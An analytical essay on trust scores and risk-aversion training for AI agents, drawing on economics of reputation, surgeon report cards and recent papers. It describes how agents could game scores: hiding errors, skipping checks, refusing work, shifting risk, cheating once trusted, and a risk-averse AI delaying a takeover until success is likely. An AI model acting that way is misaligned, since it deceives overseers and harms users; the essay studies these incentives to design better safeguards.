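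Payment is harder to arrange for work that nobody can yet evaluate, such as some safety research. Critics point out that an AI working only for pay has no reason to do better work than its employer can measure. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits and deferred payments. With a five-year delay, the $394 payment in their example becomes about $633. The AI would also need to believe that humans will eventually be able to judge the work and will still pay for it.

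Another objection is that risk aversion could conflict with good final motives. An AI that cared only about human welfare, and was risk-averse about it, might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good if following it very slightly raised the chance of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill even consider that it might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. They advise against combining CARA with a goal of simply maximising welfare, and see risk aversion as a backup for AIs trained mainly to follow instructions within limits. Developers could tell a model during training to choose the option that the CARA curve favours, so that an obedient model would comply without changing its motives.

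Risk-averse AIs might also give fewer warning signs. A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover that was likely to fail, and the failure would be dramatic evidence that something was wrong. A risk-averse AI might wait until it was more likely to succeed. The reply is that humans would have to accept a real chance of the early attempt succeeding, whereas they could pay a risk-averse AI to reveal its goals. For example, they could give it money, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it did something else with it. This may persuade fewer people than a failed takeover would, and an AI could be too cautious to accept such an offer.

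The most serious doubt is whether the training would generalise. Developers can train AIs on small gambles, but they need the caution to hold when the prize is control of the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, the caution the model learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but not perfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

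In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a different method on four Qwen and Gemma models. They wrote a description of a CARA agent's character, gave it to a copy of each model, and trained the original to respond as the copy did. The training used open-ended situations instead of menus of numerical gambles. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000, losing the $70,000 if it fails. A CARA agent with α at 0.01 chooses the gamble with the smaller prize.

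When the question format changed, the best-trained version of each Qwen model made the CARA choice 90 or 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for versions trained directly on the original format. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing gambles near the break-even point that a CARA agent would accept.

Such tests show what models choose in imagined situations, which is weak evidence of what they would do with a real opportunity to seize power. Dhoot and colleagues also found that, as a side effect of the training, all four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards. A trust score works by making an agent care about future permissions, so training for terminal risk aversion could weaken instrumental risk aversion.

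### Whose attitude to risk should the agent have?

An agent that acts for other people is often risking their money. In the report discussed earlier, Rethink Priorities argues that an AI representing a particular user should take risks as that user would. An operator with many users may prefer a different approach to risk.

Suppose 10,000 clients each have one chance to take Samuelson's bet. If their agents always accept, the clients will together gain about $500,000, and the total will almost certainly be between $450,000 and $550,000. Accepting is best for an operator that looks only at the total. But about 5,000 clients will lose $100, and the other clients' winnings don't compensate them. The long-run argument for risk neutrality assumes that a person's wins will offset their losses over many bets, so it doesn't apply to clients who each bet once, unless they share the results.

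This makes it harder to say what an agent should learn from risk-aversion training. The caution that Dhoot and colleagues trained into the Gemma models carried over strongly to gambles with computing time, but more weakly to gambles with another user's money. They had hoped it would carry over, but the weaker transfer may be an advantage for an agent that should follow its client's wishes. The caution that Ouyang and colleagues found also affected models' economic forecasts, and they warn that it could discourage valuable risk-taking.

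A trust score can impose another attitude to risk, one that neither the client nor the operator holds. Under a rule that adds 1 point for a success and deducts 4 for a failure, an agent needs an 80 percent chance of success to break even. It should therefore refuse Samuelson's bet on behalf of a client who wants to take it, even if the agent is risk-neutral and the operator would accept the bet. An operator could avoid this by scoring whether the agent followed the client's stated preferences instead of whether the bet paid off. The agent would then lose no points if the client understood and wanted the bet but lost it.

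## Does caution about the score reduce the harm designers care about?

Caution about a trust score reduces harm only if doing less harm is the easiest way for an agent to protect its score, and often it isn't. The designer wants less harm and plenty of useful work, but the agent has a reason to avoid recorded failures. It can do that by choosing easy tasks, refusing to act, hiding its mistakes or leaving the risk to someone else, none of which necessarily makes anyone safer.

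All four are forms of specification gaming, in which an agent literally meets a measured objective while defeating its purpose. The agent needn't be malicious. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda but may still exploit loopholes in how designers measure success.

A scoring rule can mislead an agent even if every record is accurate. The table scores three invented tasks under the rule that adds 1 point for a success and subtracts 4 for a failure. The values show what the user gains or loses.

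| Task | Chance of success | Value of a success | Value of a failure | Average value to the user | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 1 | −1 | 0.98 | +0.95 |
| Ambitious | 70% | 20 | −5 | 12.5 | −0.5 |
| Hazardous | 90% | 2 | −50 | −3.2 | +0.5 |

The agent raises its score by accepting the routine and hazardous tasks and declining the ambitious one, but the user would want it to accept the ambitious task and decline the hazardous one. The rule sets the same break-even probability of success, 80 percent, for every task, while the user's break-even probability depends on the stakes. It is 20 percent for the ambitious task (5/25) and about 96 percent for the hazardous one (50/52).

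### Easy tasks

The agent in the table would have to complete about 13 routine tasks to be as useful as one attempt at the ambitious task. It would earn about 12 points for the routine tasks, but lose half a point on average for the ambitious one. Tomašev and colleagues warned that agents could inflate their reputations this way, with simple, low-risk work.

An operator can adjust for difficulty by adding 1 − e points for a success and deducting e for a failure, where e is the success rate it expects on that task. If the expected rate is 70 percent, a success adds 0.3 points and a failure deducts 0.7, so an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time gains 0.1 points per task on average. If the expected rate is 99 percent, even a perfect agent gains only 0.01 points per task, so a capable agent scores higher by taking harder work.

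The adjustment works only if the operator can judge difficulty as well as the agent can. Suppose the operator gives a group of tasks a 70 percent chance of success, but half of them have a 90 percent chance and half have a 50 percent chance, and the agent can tell which are which. By accepting only the easier ones, the agent gains an average of 0.2 points per task without being any better than other agents. If most agents do this, the operator will see a 90 percent success rate and raise its expectations to match. An agent that still accepts the harder tasks will then lose an average of 0.4 points on each, so the adjustment will penalize agents for doing work that most others decline.

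Even with a perfect adjustment, an agent with a concave value curve will still prefer easy tasks, because they move its score less.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill. An agent couldn't use a long record of simple data entry to win work translating legal documents. But it could still build up its translation credential with the easiest legal documents. A more direct remedy is to assign tasks instead of letting agents choose them, so that an agent can avoid a hard task only by refusing it.

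### Inaction

Under the rule in the table, refusing a task does not lower an agent's score. An agent that would succeed at 70 percent of its tasks therefore protects its score best by refusing all of them, which leaves no failures on its record.

Caution can also reduce the number of right answers. In He and colleagues' experiment with confidence targets, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the smaller model's wrong answers from roughly 26 to 10 per 100 questions, but also cut its right answers from about 55 to 41. (These figures are approximate because they are calculated from averages over eight benchmarks.) The model lost almost one right answer for each wrong answer it avoided. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does serious damage, as a target of 0.9 implies, but a poor one if a wrong answer is only a nuisance.

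Doing less doesn't guarantee safety. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, heavily penalized navigation agents achieved almost nothing and still far exceeded their safety budget in the worst episodes.

An operator can counter this caution by deducting points for needless refusals. If the agent loses d points for refusing, the break-even probability falls from l/(g + l) to (l − d)/(g + l). A 1-point deduction lowers it from 80 to 60 percent, so the agent would attempt the ambitious task. The operator should not penalize justified refusals. An agent that carries out a malicious instruction may suffer unfair damage to its reputation, and Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question or reject such requests. If the operator can review only one refusal in ten, it has to deduct 10 points for each needless one it finds to keep the average deduction at 1 point per needless refusal.

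Like doing nothing, asking a human for approval can protect an agent's score. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 4, but failures don't count if a person approved the action. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time then averages 0.75 points per task if it acts alone and 0.95 if it asks first, so always asking maximizes its score. Tomašev and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause alarm fatigue, in which overseers start to approve actions without checking them carefully. The approvals would still protect the agent's score, but they would prevent little harm. The reviewer would take the blame for outcomes without meaningful control over them, a position researchers call a moral crumple zone.

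A small point deduction for each approval request would help. Approval saves the agent 4(1 − p) points on average, where p is its chance of success, so with a deduction of 0.4 points it should ask only if the chance of failure is above 10 percent. The deduction should be smaller for actions that could do more damage. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose that routine, predictable actions go ahead without interruption, while uncertain ones require a justification or human intervention.

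### Concealment

A penalty for failure also gives an agent a reason to hide failures. Suppose the database agent has corrupted some records and nobody has noticed. It loses 4 points if it admits the error and 20 if it hides the error and the operator finds out. If the chance of detection is q, hiding the error loses 20q points on average, so hiding is better for the score when q is below 20 percent.

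The temptation to hide an error is stronger near a threshold. An agent with 702 points that needs 700 to keep its better tools is certain to lose them if it admits the error. In the earlier example, losing them meant 20 tasks next month instead of 50. If being caught would also leave it with 20 tasks, the agent gains by hiding the error unless detection is certain. If the operator instead suspends agents for hiding errors, leaving them with no tasks, hiding still gives the agent more tasks on average when the chance of detection is below 60 percent.

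An agent with a very low score also has less to lose from detection. With 10 points left, it can lose only 10 of the 20, so hiding protects its score if the chance of detection is below 40 percent. The operator would therefore need the best detection for the agents with the worst records.

An operator can encourage honesty by giving credit for disclosure. If it returns 3 of the 4 points to an agent that reports its own error, hiding the error benefits the agent only when the chance of detection is below 5 percent. But an agent that expects to report its failures then loses only 1 point for each, so its break-even probability falls from 80 to 50 percent and it will take more risks. If the credit were larger than the deduction, the agent could earn points by making mistakes and reporting them.

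Better detection avoids this trade-off, because it discourages hiding errors without reducing the penalty for making them. Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering an agent's reputation retroactively if an error comes to light after the task closes, even if the dispute deadline has passed. This gives the agent an incentive to repair an error nobody has found yet, provided it will still have reason to protect its score when the error could surface.

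However, small improvements in detection may not achieve much. *Censorship and reputation* (Hauser) models a firm that can censor bad news about itself. The firm's investment and quality are low until censorship becomes expensive enough. Its payoffs then jump, and in some equilibria its quality is always high in the long run. If trust scores work the same way, hiding errors has to become quite difficult before agents do better work.

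An agent can also avoid finding out that it has made an error. Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026) describe people who deliberately don't acquire information, although they could easily get it, because others might obtain it and use it against them. They use the example of a genetic test for Huntington's disease. Less than 10 percent of people with the predisposition take the test, even though it is cheap and accurate. (Someone who simply dreads bad news doesn't meet their definition.)

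The database agent could likewise skip the check that would show whether the records survived. It would then have nothing to admit, so giving credit for disclosure wouldn't help. The operator would have to require the check and deduct points for skipping it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend mandatory verification for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data, partly because they expect agents to skip expensive safety checks to compete on price and speed.

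### Displacement

The only other way for an agent to keep a clean record is to move the risk to another agent, to the user or to an outcome the score doesn't measure.

Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of failing at a delicate step, which gives it an expected loss of 0.4 points on its trust score. It can pass the step to a cheaper agent that fails 30 percent of the time. If the failure counts only against the cheaper agent, the first agent's expected loss drops to zero while the chance of harm triples.

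Tomašev and colleagues would make each agent responsible for all the work it delegates. The first agent would then lose 1.2 points on average by delegating the step, so it should do the step itself. In a long chain, though, the person at the top can't realistically audit every subcontractor. The framework therefore includes "liability firebreaks", stages at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for renewed authority. Accepting liability means little if the agent has only a few points left to lose, and asking for authority brings back alarm fatigue.

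An agent can move risk to the user by writing a command that deletes files and telling the user to run it. The agent's log then contains no deletion. An operator can prevent this by scoring the results of the agent's advice, although it is often hard to tell whether the advice or the user was at fault.

The people who rate an agent may not be the people it harms. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* studied vehicle emission inspections in California. Motorists were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, and a firm's failure rate across all its customers also affected demand. An inspector who wants repeat business therefore has a reason to pass dirty cars, which harms everyone who breathes the exhaust. An agent scored by its users has a similar reason to please them even when that harms other people.

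Adding a neglected harm to the score helps reduce that harm but can push the agent towards other harms. Operators can also monitor some outcomes without scoring them. If the scored outcomes improve while the unscored ones get worse, the agent may be shifting risk to the unscored outcomes instead of reducing it.

### Surgeons' report cards

Heart surgeons have faced a very similar scoring system. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added the rates of individual surgeons. Pennsylvania started publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, so they were already using the main remedy for scores that reward choosing easy tasks.

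Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why surgeons might avoid very ill patients even when report cards adjust for patients' risk. Surgeons can see things the adjustment misses, such as the severity of a patient's diabetes. Weak surgeons may do almost as well as strong ones with healthy patients, so they can hide the difference by treating only those patients. Risk-averse surgeons may fear a few unlucky deaths more than they value a few lucky survivals. In an earlier survey they cite, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

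To find out whether patients were better off, Dranove and colleagues needed a group that surgeons couldn't select, so they used heart attack patients. Hospitals have little choice about whom they admit in an emergency, whereas bypass surgery is usually planned. The data covered about 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients and 970,000 elderly bypass patients in the United States between 1987 and 1994. They compared changes in treatment and outcomes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They counted heart attack patients as sicker if they had been in hospital during the previous year.

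| Patients | Outcome within a year | Estimated effect of report cards |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | Death | Down about 1 percentage point |
| All heart attack patients | Bypass surgery | Up 0.6 to 0.9 points, from about 13% |
| All heart attack patients | Hospital spending | Up about 4% |
| Sicker heart attack patients | Angioplasty, an alternative to bypass surgery | Down 1.5 to 1.7 points, from about 9% |
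| Sicker heart attack patients | Return to hospital with heart failure | Up about 2 points |

Hospitals performed more bypass operations, but the increase was entirely among healthier patients. Bypass patients in the two states became 4 to 5 percent less ill relative to those elsewhere, as measured by their hospital costs in the year before surgery. Heart attack patients showed no such decline in illness. Healthier patients gained slightly from the additional surgery, while sicker patients had more heart failure and more repeat heart attacks. The death rate among sicker patients rose by about 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other.

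Dranove and colleagues argue that deaths after surgery fell under the report cards because surgeons were operating on healthier people. They say earlier studies of New York couldn't detect this because they looked only at patients who had surgery. Two of those studies, Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998), credited the report cards with large improvements in care and found little sign that sicker patients had lost out. Dranove and colleagues got similar results when they applied the same methods to the bypass patients in their own data.

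Some of the improvement may still have been real. Other studies found that poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients and that highly rated ones attracted more business. Sicker heart attack patients also became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better able to treat them. But some surveys suggest report cards had little influence on decisions.

The harm to sicker patients is fairly strong evidence that a score can improve while outcomes get worse, but it comes from at most the first four years of the programmes in only two states, where something else could have changed at the same time. When the researchers used only three neighbouring states for comparison, the shift towards healthier patients and the harm to sicker ones remained, but the increase in spending was no longer statistically significant. They also say that hospitals might improve in the longer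 run, as weak surgeons stop operating and others build their skills.

They suggest scoring hospitals on everyone with an illness, not just the patients the hospitals choose to operate on. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence of a shift towards healthier patients there. Heart failure rates in the two states fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. This only weakly supports the remedy, because those report cards used less detailed data and California's took effect only in 1994. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a score based on every task it received, including the ones it refused.

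Keeping the results private might also discourage selection. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) argues that surgeons have less reason to select patients if the public can't see the report cards, but concludes that report cards improve quality only when they are public. Trust scores have the same problem, because the permissions that motivate an agent to be careful also motivate it to game the score.

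### Bad reputation

Surgeons protected their records by turning patients away, but the expert in *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) accepts the customer and then deliberately provides the wrong service. The model is unusual because the expert's concern for his reputation destroys all the value of his work, even though he is honest and wants exactly what the customer wants.

The expert is a car mechanic. Each customer's car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic prefers to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Customers can see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them. They can choose not to hire him.

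Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one costs her 2, and customers start out 99 percent sure that the mechanic is good. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines he sees and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Customers put the chance that he is bad at 56 percent after seven replacements in a row and 72 percent after eight. If they expect a good mechanic to be honest, they will hire only when that chance is below two-thirds, so they stop hiring him after the eighth replacement.

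Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, and the next car also needs one. If he replaces it, he will never work again, but a useless tune-up would prove that he is good, because a bad mechanic never does one. According to *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), he will choose the tune-up if his discount factor is at least (u + w)/(2u + w), where u is the value of the right repair and w is the loss from the wrong one. With these numbers the threshold is 0.75, so he will do the wrong repair if the next customer matters to him at least three-quarters as much as the present one.

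The eighth customer can work this out, so she expects a tune-up from a good mechanic and a new engine from a bad one, whatever her car needs. Either repair is wrong half the time and leaves her 0.5 worse off on average, so she stays away. Seven replacements are then enough to end the mechanic's business, which gives him the same reason to do the wrong repair after six. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, so even the first doesn't hire him.

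Wolitzky proves that no customer ever hires a sufficiently patient mechanic if customers always hire one they know to be good. Without that assumption, customers may hire him occasionally, but his average payoff approaches zero as he becomes more patient. Customers avoid him because of his concern for the future. If he cared only about the current customer, he would do the right repair every time, and customers would hire him.

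*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies the main conditions for this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and any behaviour that would attract them must sometimes look like the behaviour of a bad expert. News about whether past repairs worked doesn't solve the problem unless it is perfectly accurate. The result can disappear if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic does the right repair regardless of his reputation.

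*Bad Reputation* has a clear parallel in an agent that sometimes has to delete data or revoke access. An operator who can't tell whether the deletions were necessary may be unable to distinguish a careful agent from a destructive one. An agent that avoids drastic actions to look safe could leave dangerous files in place, so its caution would do harm. Operators who expected this would have little reason to use it for that work.

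The parallel is weaker for an operator that keeps the same agent for years. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A long-term operator can risk a few bad results to learn how reliable the agent is, while a single customer gains nothing by testing a mechanic for later customers. Markets where strangers choose agents by reputation are closer to the mechanic's situation. Reputation can still cause problems in long relationships. *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting* models an agent that wants a principal to keep using it for as long as possible, whether or not it is good, and finds that reputational incentives can be "exceedingly strong" unless both sides behave as inefficiently as possible.

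### When caution about the score does reduce harm

Caution about the score matches the designer's intention if the agent can protect its score only by doing the same work more safely. The database example nearly meets this condition, because the operator has assigned the task, both methods complete it, and corrupted records lower the agent's score straight away. An agent with 710 points therefore rehearses the change, which is also what the customer would want. If the corruption took six months to surface, the live change would appear to succeed every time and earn 10 points instead of 2. The agent would then have a reason to skip the rehearsal, at least if it didn't care about its score six months later.

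Making points proportional to what the user gains or loses also helps. The ambitious task in the first table would then add 20 points or deduct 5, and the hazardous one would add 2 or deduct 50. An agent that maximizes its average score would accept the ambitious task and decline the hazardous one, as the user would want. But this fails for an agent with only 10 points left, because it can lose only those 10. It would gain 0.8 points on average from the hazardous task (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10), so the operator would have to block the task directly.

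To check whether caution is working, an operator can follow Dranove and colleagues and measure results across every task that arrived, including those the agent refused, escalated or passed on. If recorded failures fall but total harm does not, or if harm falls only because much less useful work gets done, the agent is protecting its score at the expense of the score's purpose.

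## Does the caution last once trust has been earned?

An agent's caution lasts only while it gains more by keeping its reputation than by sacrificing it. A good trust score gives the agent something to lose, but it also brings better tools and larger jobs, which increase what the agent could gain through abuse. An agent that has protected its score for a long time may therefore serve its own goals better by taking a single action that ruins it.

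### When a reputation is worth spending

Suppose honest work earns an agent w in each period, and the agent values a reward one period from now at δ times the same reward today. Staying honest forever is then worth w + δw + δ²w + …, or w/(1 − δ). Alternatively, the agent can abuse its permissions for a one-time gain of G, lose its reputation, and start again next period from a position worth R. It should stay honest if

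w/(1 − δ) ≥ G + δR

If w is 1 and δ is 0.95, honesty is worth 20. That is more than a gain of 15 if the agent can never start again. But if a new identity would be worth 10, cheating is worth 15 + 0.95 × 10 = 24.5, and the agent should cheat. (The gain need not be money. It could be anything the agent wants and its permissions let it take.)

The value of a new identity depends mostly on how quickly the agent can use it to regain trust. Suppose a new identity earns nothing for a while and then gets full trust. In this example, the wait must last at least 27 periods to keep the agent honest. If it lasts only ten, the agent can keep cheating and rebuilding trust forever, which is worth about 35.

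A slow scoring system also makes cheating more attractive. Suppose the agent gains only 6 each time it cheats and can't restart. If the score falls at once, honesty is clearly better. If the score takes four periods to react, the agent can cheat four times before it falls, gaining about 22 in total.

The discount factor must also include the chance that the operator replaces the agent. If that lowers δ to 0.9, honesty is worth only 10, and the agent should take the gain of 15 even if doing so means it can never work again.

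### Why more trust can raise the temptation

An operator can create the temptation by promoting the agent. Suppose an agent with standard tools earns 1 per period and could gain 5 by abusing them. A promotion raises its earnings to 1.5 per period and gives it control of a payment system, from which it could gain 40. With δ at 0.95 and no restart, staying honest was worth 20 before the promotion, more than the 5 from abuse, but is worth 30 after it, less than the 40 from abuse. The agent's goals haven't changed and its good record was accurate, but it earned that record when it had less to gain from abuse.

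Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice for markets where AI agents sell services. An agent's reputation consists of its average rating and its "maturity", the amount of evidence supporting that rating. Together they determine the volume of business customers entrust to it. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee or cheat and take a much larger share of the volume. An agent that cheats may have to pay a fixed cost to get back into business, and it continues from a worse position.

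Gatta and colleagues define temptation as the value of cheating minus the value of honesty. A better reputation never makes the agent worse off, but it can raise or lower temptation, because a larger volume increases both the future fees and the amount the agent can take now. They find that when reputations change very slowly, temptation rises with reputation if θ, the share a cheater can take, is greater than f/(1 − δ), where f is the fee, and falls if θ is smaller.

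In their numerical examples, the fee is usually 6 percent and a cheater takes 70 percent. The table applies their formulas to those values, with a fixed cost of 0.05 and a new identity that handles 1 percent of the maximum volume.

| Share of maximum volume | Honesty, δ = 0.9 | Cheating, δ = 0.9 | Honesty, δ = 0.95 | Cheating, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
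| 60% | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.66 |

The less patient agent should cheat once it handles more than about 45 percent of the maximum volume. Below that, the fixed loss from starting again deters it. For the more patient agent, every increase in trust adds to the reason to be honest. So the same reputation system can make one agent safer and another more dangerous as they gain trust, and an operator who can't observe how much an agent cares about the future won't know which kind it has.

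The formula assumes that a cheater hardly ever rebuilds its reputation. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer, the formula was accurate when each period's feedback was weighted at about 0.001. At weights of 0.1 or 0.2 it was much less accurate, and temptation could rise with reputation in some ranges and fall in others. The model also assumes that the agent wants only income and that cheating always has the same effect on its reputation. Gatta and colleagues have no data from real agent markets.

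Even an agent that never cheats may become less careful. In a version of the model where agents always stay honest, an agent's effort never increases as its rating improves, and can fall, because each further improvement attracts less new business. But effort tends to rise with maturity, because a better rating is worth more when a long record supports it.

### New identities

Gatta and colleagues show that an agent has more reason to cheat if it can keep a damaged reputation than if it has to start from nothing. Suppose an agent's rating and maturity are both 0.9, and each period's feedback has a weight of 0.1. Cheating once lowers its rating to 0.81, but its long record survives, so it keeps about 95 percent of its business, compared with about 1 percent under a new identity. A score that averages over a long record can therefore fall too little after a single serious abuse.

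A new identity becomes attractive to an agent when its old reputation is worth less than a newcomer's. Researchers call switching identities for this reason whitewashing, and *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) lists it among the known weaknesses of trust models.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how whitewashing harms the other members of an online community. Members meet at random in each period, and each can cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see each name's record.

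If people can't change their names, members can punish anyone who misbehaved in the previous period, and nearly everyone cooperates. A defector who can get a new name for free escapes this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then one slip or one malicious member would end all cooperation.

A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with occasional defection from established members. Members then lose enough by starting again that they prefer to keep a good name, but honest newcomers suffer as well. If a tenth of the members leave in each period, this wastes about 5 percent of what full cooperation would produce. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes.

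Microsoft's toolkit imposes a kind of dues on agents by starting them at the bottom of the scale. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a slow start with low stakes is less efficient than letting established members take something from newcomers, because the value lost in a slow start goes to nobody. But the damage an untested agent could do with powerful tools is a good reason for a slow start, and their model doesn't count it.

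An entry fee could replace the dues, but the right fee depends on how much a member values money. Suppose a rich member cares about money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. Defecting under a new name gains 1 point each time, so the fee must be at least 100 to deter the rich member. At that fee, a poor member who expects to earn 10 points in total would never join.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person only one per community, using encryption so that even the intermediary can't tell which identifier belongs to whom. This is harder to apply to AI agents because an owner can make unlimited copies of an agent, so the intermediary would have to limit identifiers per owner instead of per agent.

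An operator that runs its own agents can control their identities and refuse to give a suspended agent a new one. Open markets are more exposed to suspended agents returning under new identities. Gatta and colleagues discuss ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. It gives each agent a lasting identifier and a public record, but doesn't tie either to a person or company that anyone could hold responsible.

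### Small jobs and large ones

An agent can also build its reputation in transactions where cheating gains little, then cheat when the gain is large. Researchers who study online markets call this the value imbalance problem. *ReputationPro* (2013) describes the problem on eBay, where a buyer could rate any transaction +1, 0 or −1, so a malicious seller could earn a good reputation by honestly selling cheap goods. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) lists value imbalance among the cheating strategies that Kerr and Cohen studied, along with exploiting slow updates, re-entering under a new name and cheating before leaving the market.

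In an example from *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013), a seller completes five honest transactions worth 700 each and then cheats on one worth 2,000. The seller's honesty rate is 83 percent if every transaction counts equally and 64 percent if transactions are weighted by value. The paper proposes a larger deduction for cheating on a larger transaction, but the deduction comes only after the buyer has lost the money.

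*ReputationPro* argues that a trust rating should depend on the upcoming transaction as well as past ones. A hundred correct $10 refunds are weak evidence that an AI agent would handle a $50,000 payment honestly. Tomašev and colleagues would cap transaction values for agents with little trust. A highly trusted agent could still gain by abusing that trust if one abuse were worth more than its future work, which suggests capping its transactions too, at a level low enough to prevent this.

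Some agents can cheat repeatedly without lasting damage to their reputation. Under the running average described earlier, eleven perfect tasks made up for one failure. If the agent keeps its permissions during the temporary drop, it can cheat on every twelfth task indefinitely. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that malicious agents can always find a cycle like this for four well-known trust models. A fifth model, AER, resists any fixed cycle because regaining the same trust takes more good behaviour each time. That protection would presumably disappear if the agent could start again under a new name.

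Designers may miss these strategies if they test a system only against simple opponents. Kerr (2008), in *Smart cheaters do prosper*, pointed out that researchers often evaluated trust systems using agents that cheat at random, whereas an AI agent that understands the scoring rule would choose when to cheat.

### An agent that wants trust for its own sake

All these agents treat trust as a means to something else. One proposal is instead to make human trust the ultimate goal of an advanced AI, which would try to maximise the total trust people place in it over time. Such an AI would have no reason to sacrifice its reputation for money or power, because those would be useful to it only for gaining more trust.

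The argument that an AI that wanted lasting trust would be honest depends on the fact that trust takes a long time to build but can be lost as soon as a lie is discovered. A politician may need trust only until an election, and a fraudster only until the payment arrives, so deception can suit them both. An AI that wanted to be trusted indefinitely would have to keep every lie hidden for just as long.

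Suppose honesty earns 50 units of trust in every period, while deception earns 90 until people discover it and 10 afterwards. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, honesty is worth 1,000 units. Deception is worth about 840 if people discover it after ten periods and about 1,230 if they discover it after twenty. An AI with a δ of 0.9 would choose deception even if people discovered it after ten periods. So patience favours honesty only if people are likely to uncover the lie fairly soon.

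Critics object that the AI might stay honest only until it could safely manipulate the measure of trust. If the measure were a survey, for example, it could bribe or threaten people into giving the answers it wanted. Getting caught may not hurt the AI much either, since people often stay loyal to leaders they know have lied. Defenders reply that these followers may still trust the leader to serve their interests, which is different from trusting him to tell the truth. They also suggest measuring trust in several ways and excluding any trust the AI gains through pressure or drugs.

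The critics have the stronger argument. An AI that is patient enough to be honest today is also patient enough to wait until it can lie without being caught, and the defenders concede that they can't rule this out. They could add a rule that the AI must always be honest, but then the rule would be keeping the AI honest, rather than the desire for trust.

Greater patience creates another problem, because an AI that cared enough about trust in the distant future might imprison the people alive today to prevent wars, expecting later generations to be grateful. Discounting future trust would weaken that incentive but also make short-lived deception more attractive.

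### Stakes

An operator can add to what a cheater loses by requiring a stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In the first example, cheating was worth 24.5 and honesty 20, so a stake of 4.5 would make them equal. But money in a deposit can't earn anything elsewhere. If it could have earned 2 percent per period, a stake of K costs an honest agent 0.02K/(1 − 0.95), or 0.4K, over its future. The stake then has to be at least 7.5. If the money could have earned 5 percent, no stake would be enough, because a larger deposit would make honesty and cheating less attractive by the same amount. (This ignores any stake that a new identity would have to post.)

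Gatta and colleagues find the same turning point in their model. When the cost of tying up money is greater than 1 − δ per period, a larger stake can make cheating relatively more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. But when reputations change very slowly, a larger stake never makes an honest agent cheat, as long as the cost of the stake stays below the agent's fee. Gatta and colleagues leave stakes above that limit for future work.

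With the table's values for δ = 0.9 and a cost of 3 percent per period for tying up money, a stake of about 8 percent of the volume would keep even the most trusted agent honest. An agent that cared nothing about the future would need a stake of about 61 percent. The stake can therefore be small only when reputation already gives the agent most of its incentive to stay honest.

Stakes can also make honest agents put in less effort, because they reduce the profit from attracting more business. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Operators could also lower the cost of the stake by paying interest on it.

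### Underwriting and compensation

A stake may not cover the damage, so a user may also want insurance. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for payments to AI agents. A third party holds the agent's fee until an evaluator confirms that the work meets the agreement. If the agent must also handle the user's money, an underwriter can guarantee that money for a premium and can require the agent to post collateral. If the agent fails in a way the policy covers, the collateral pays for part of the loss and the underwriter pays the rest, up to the policy's limit.

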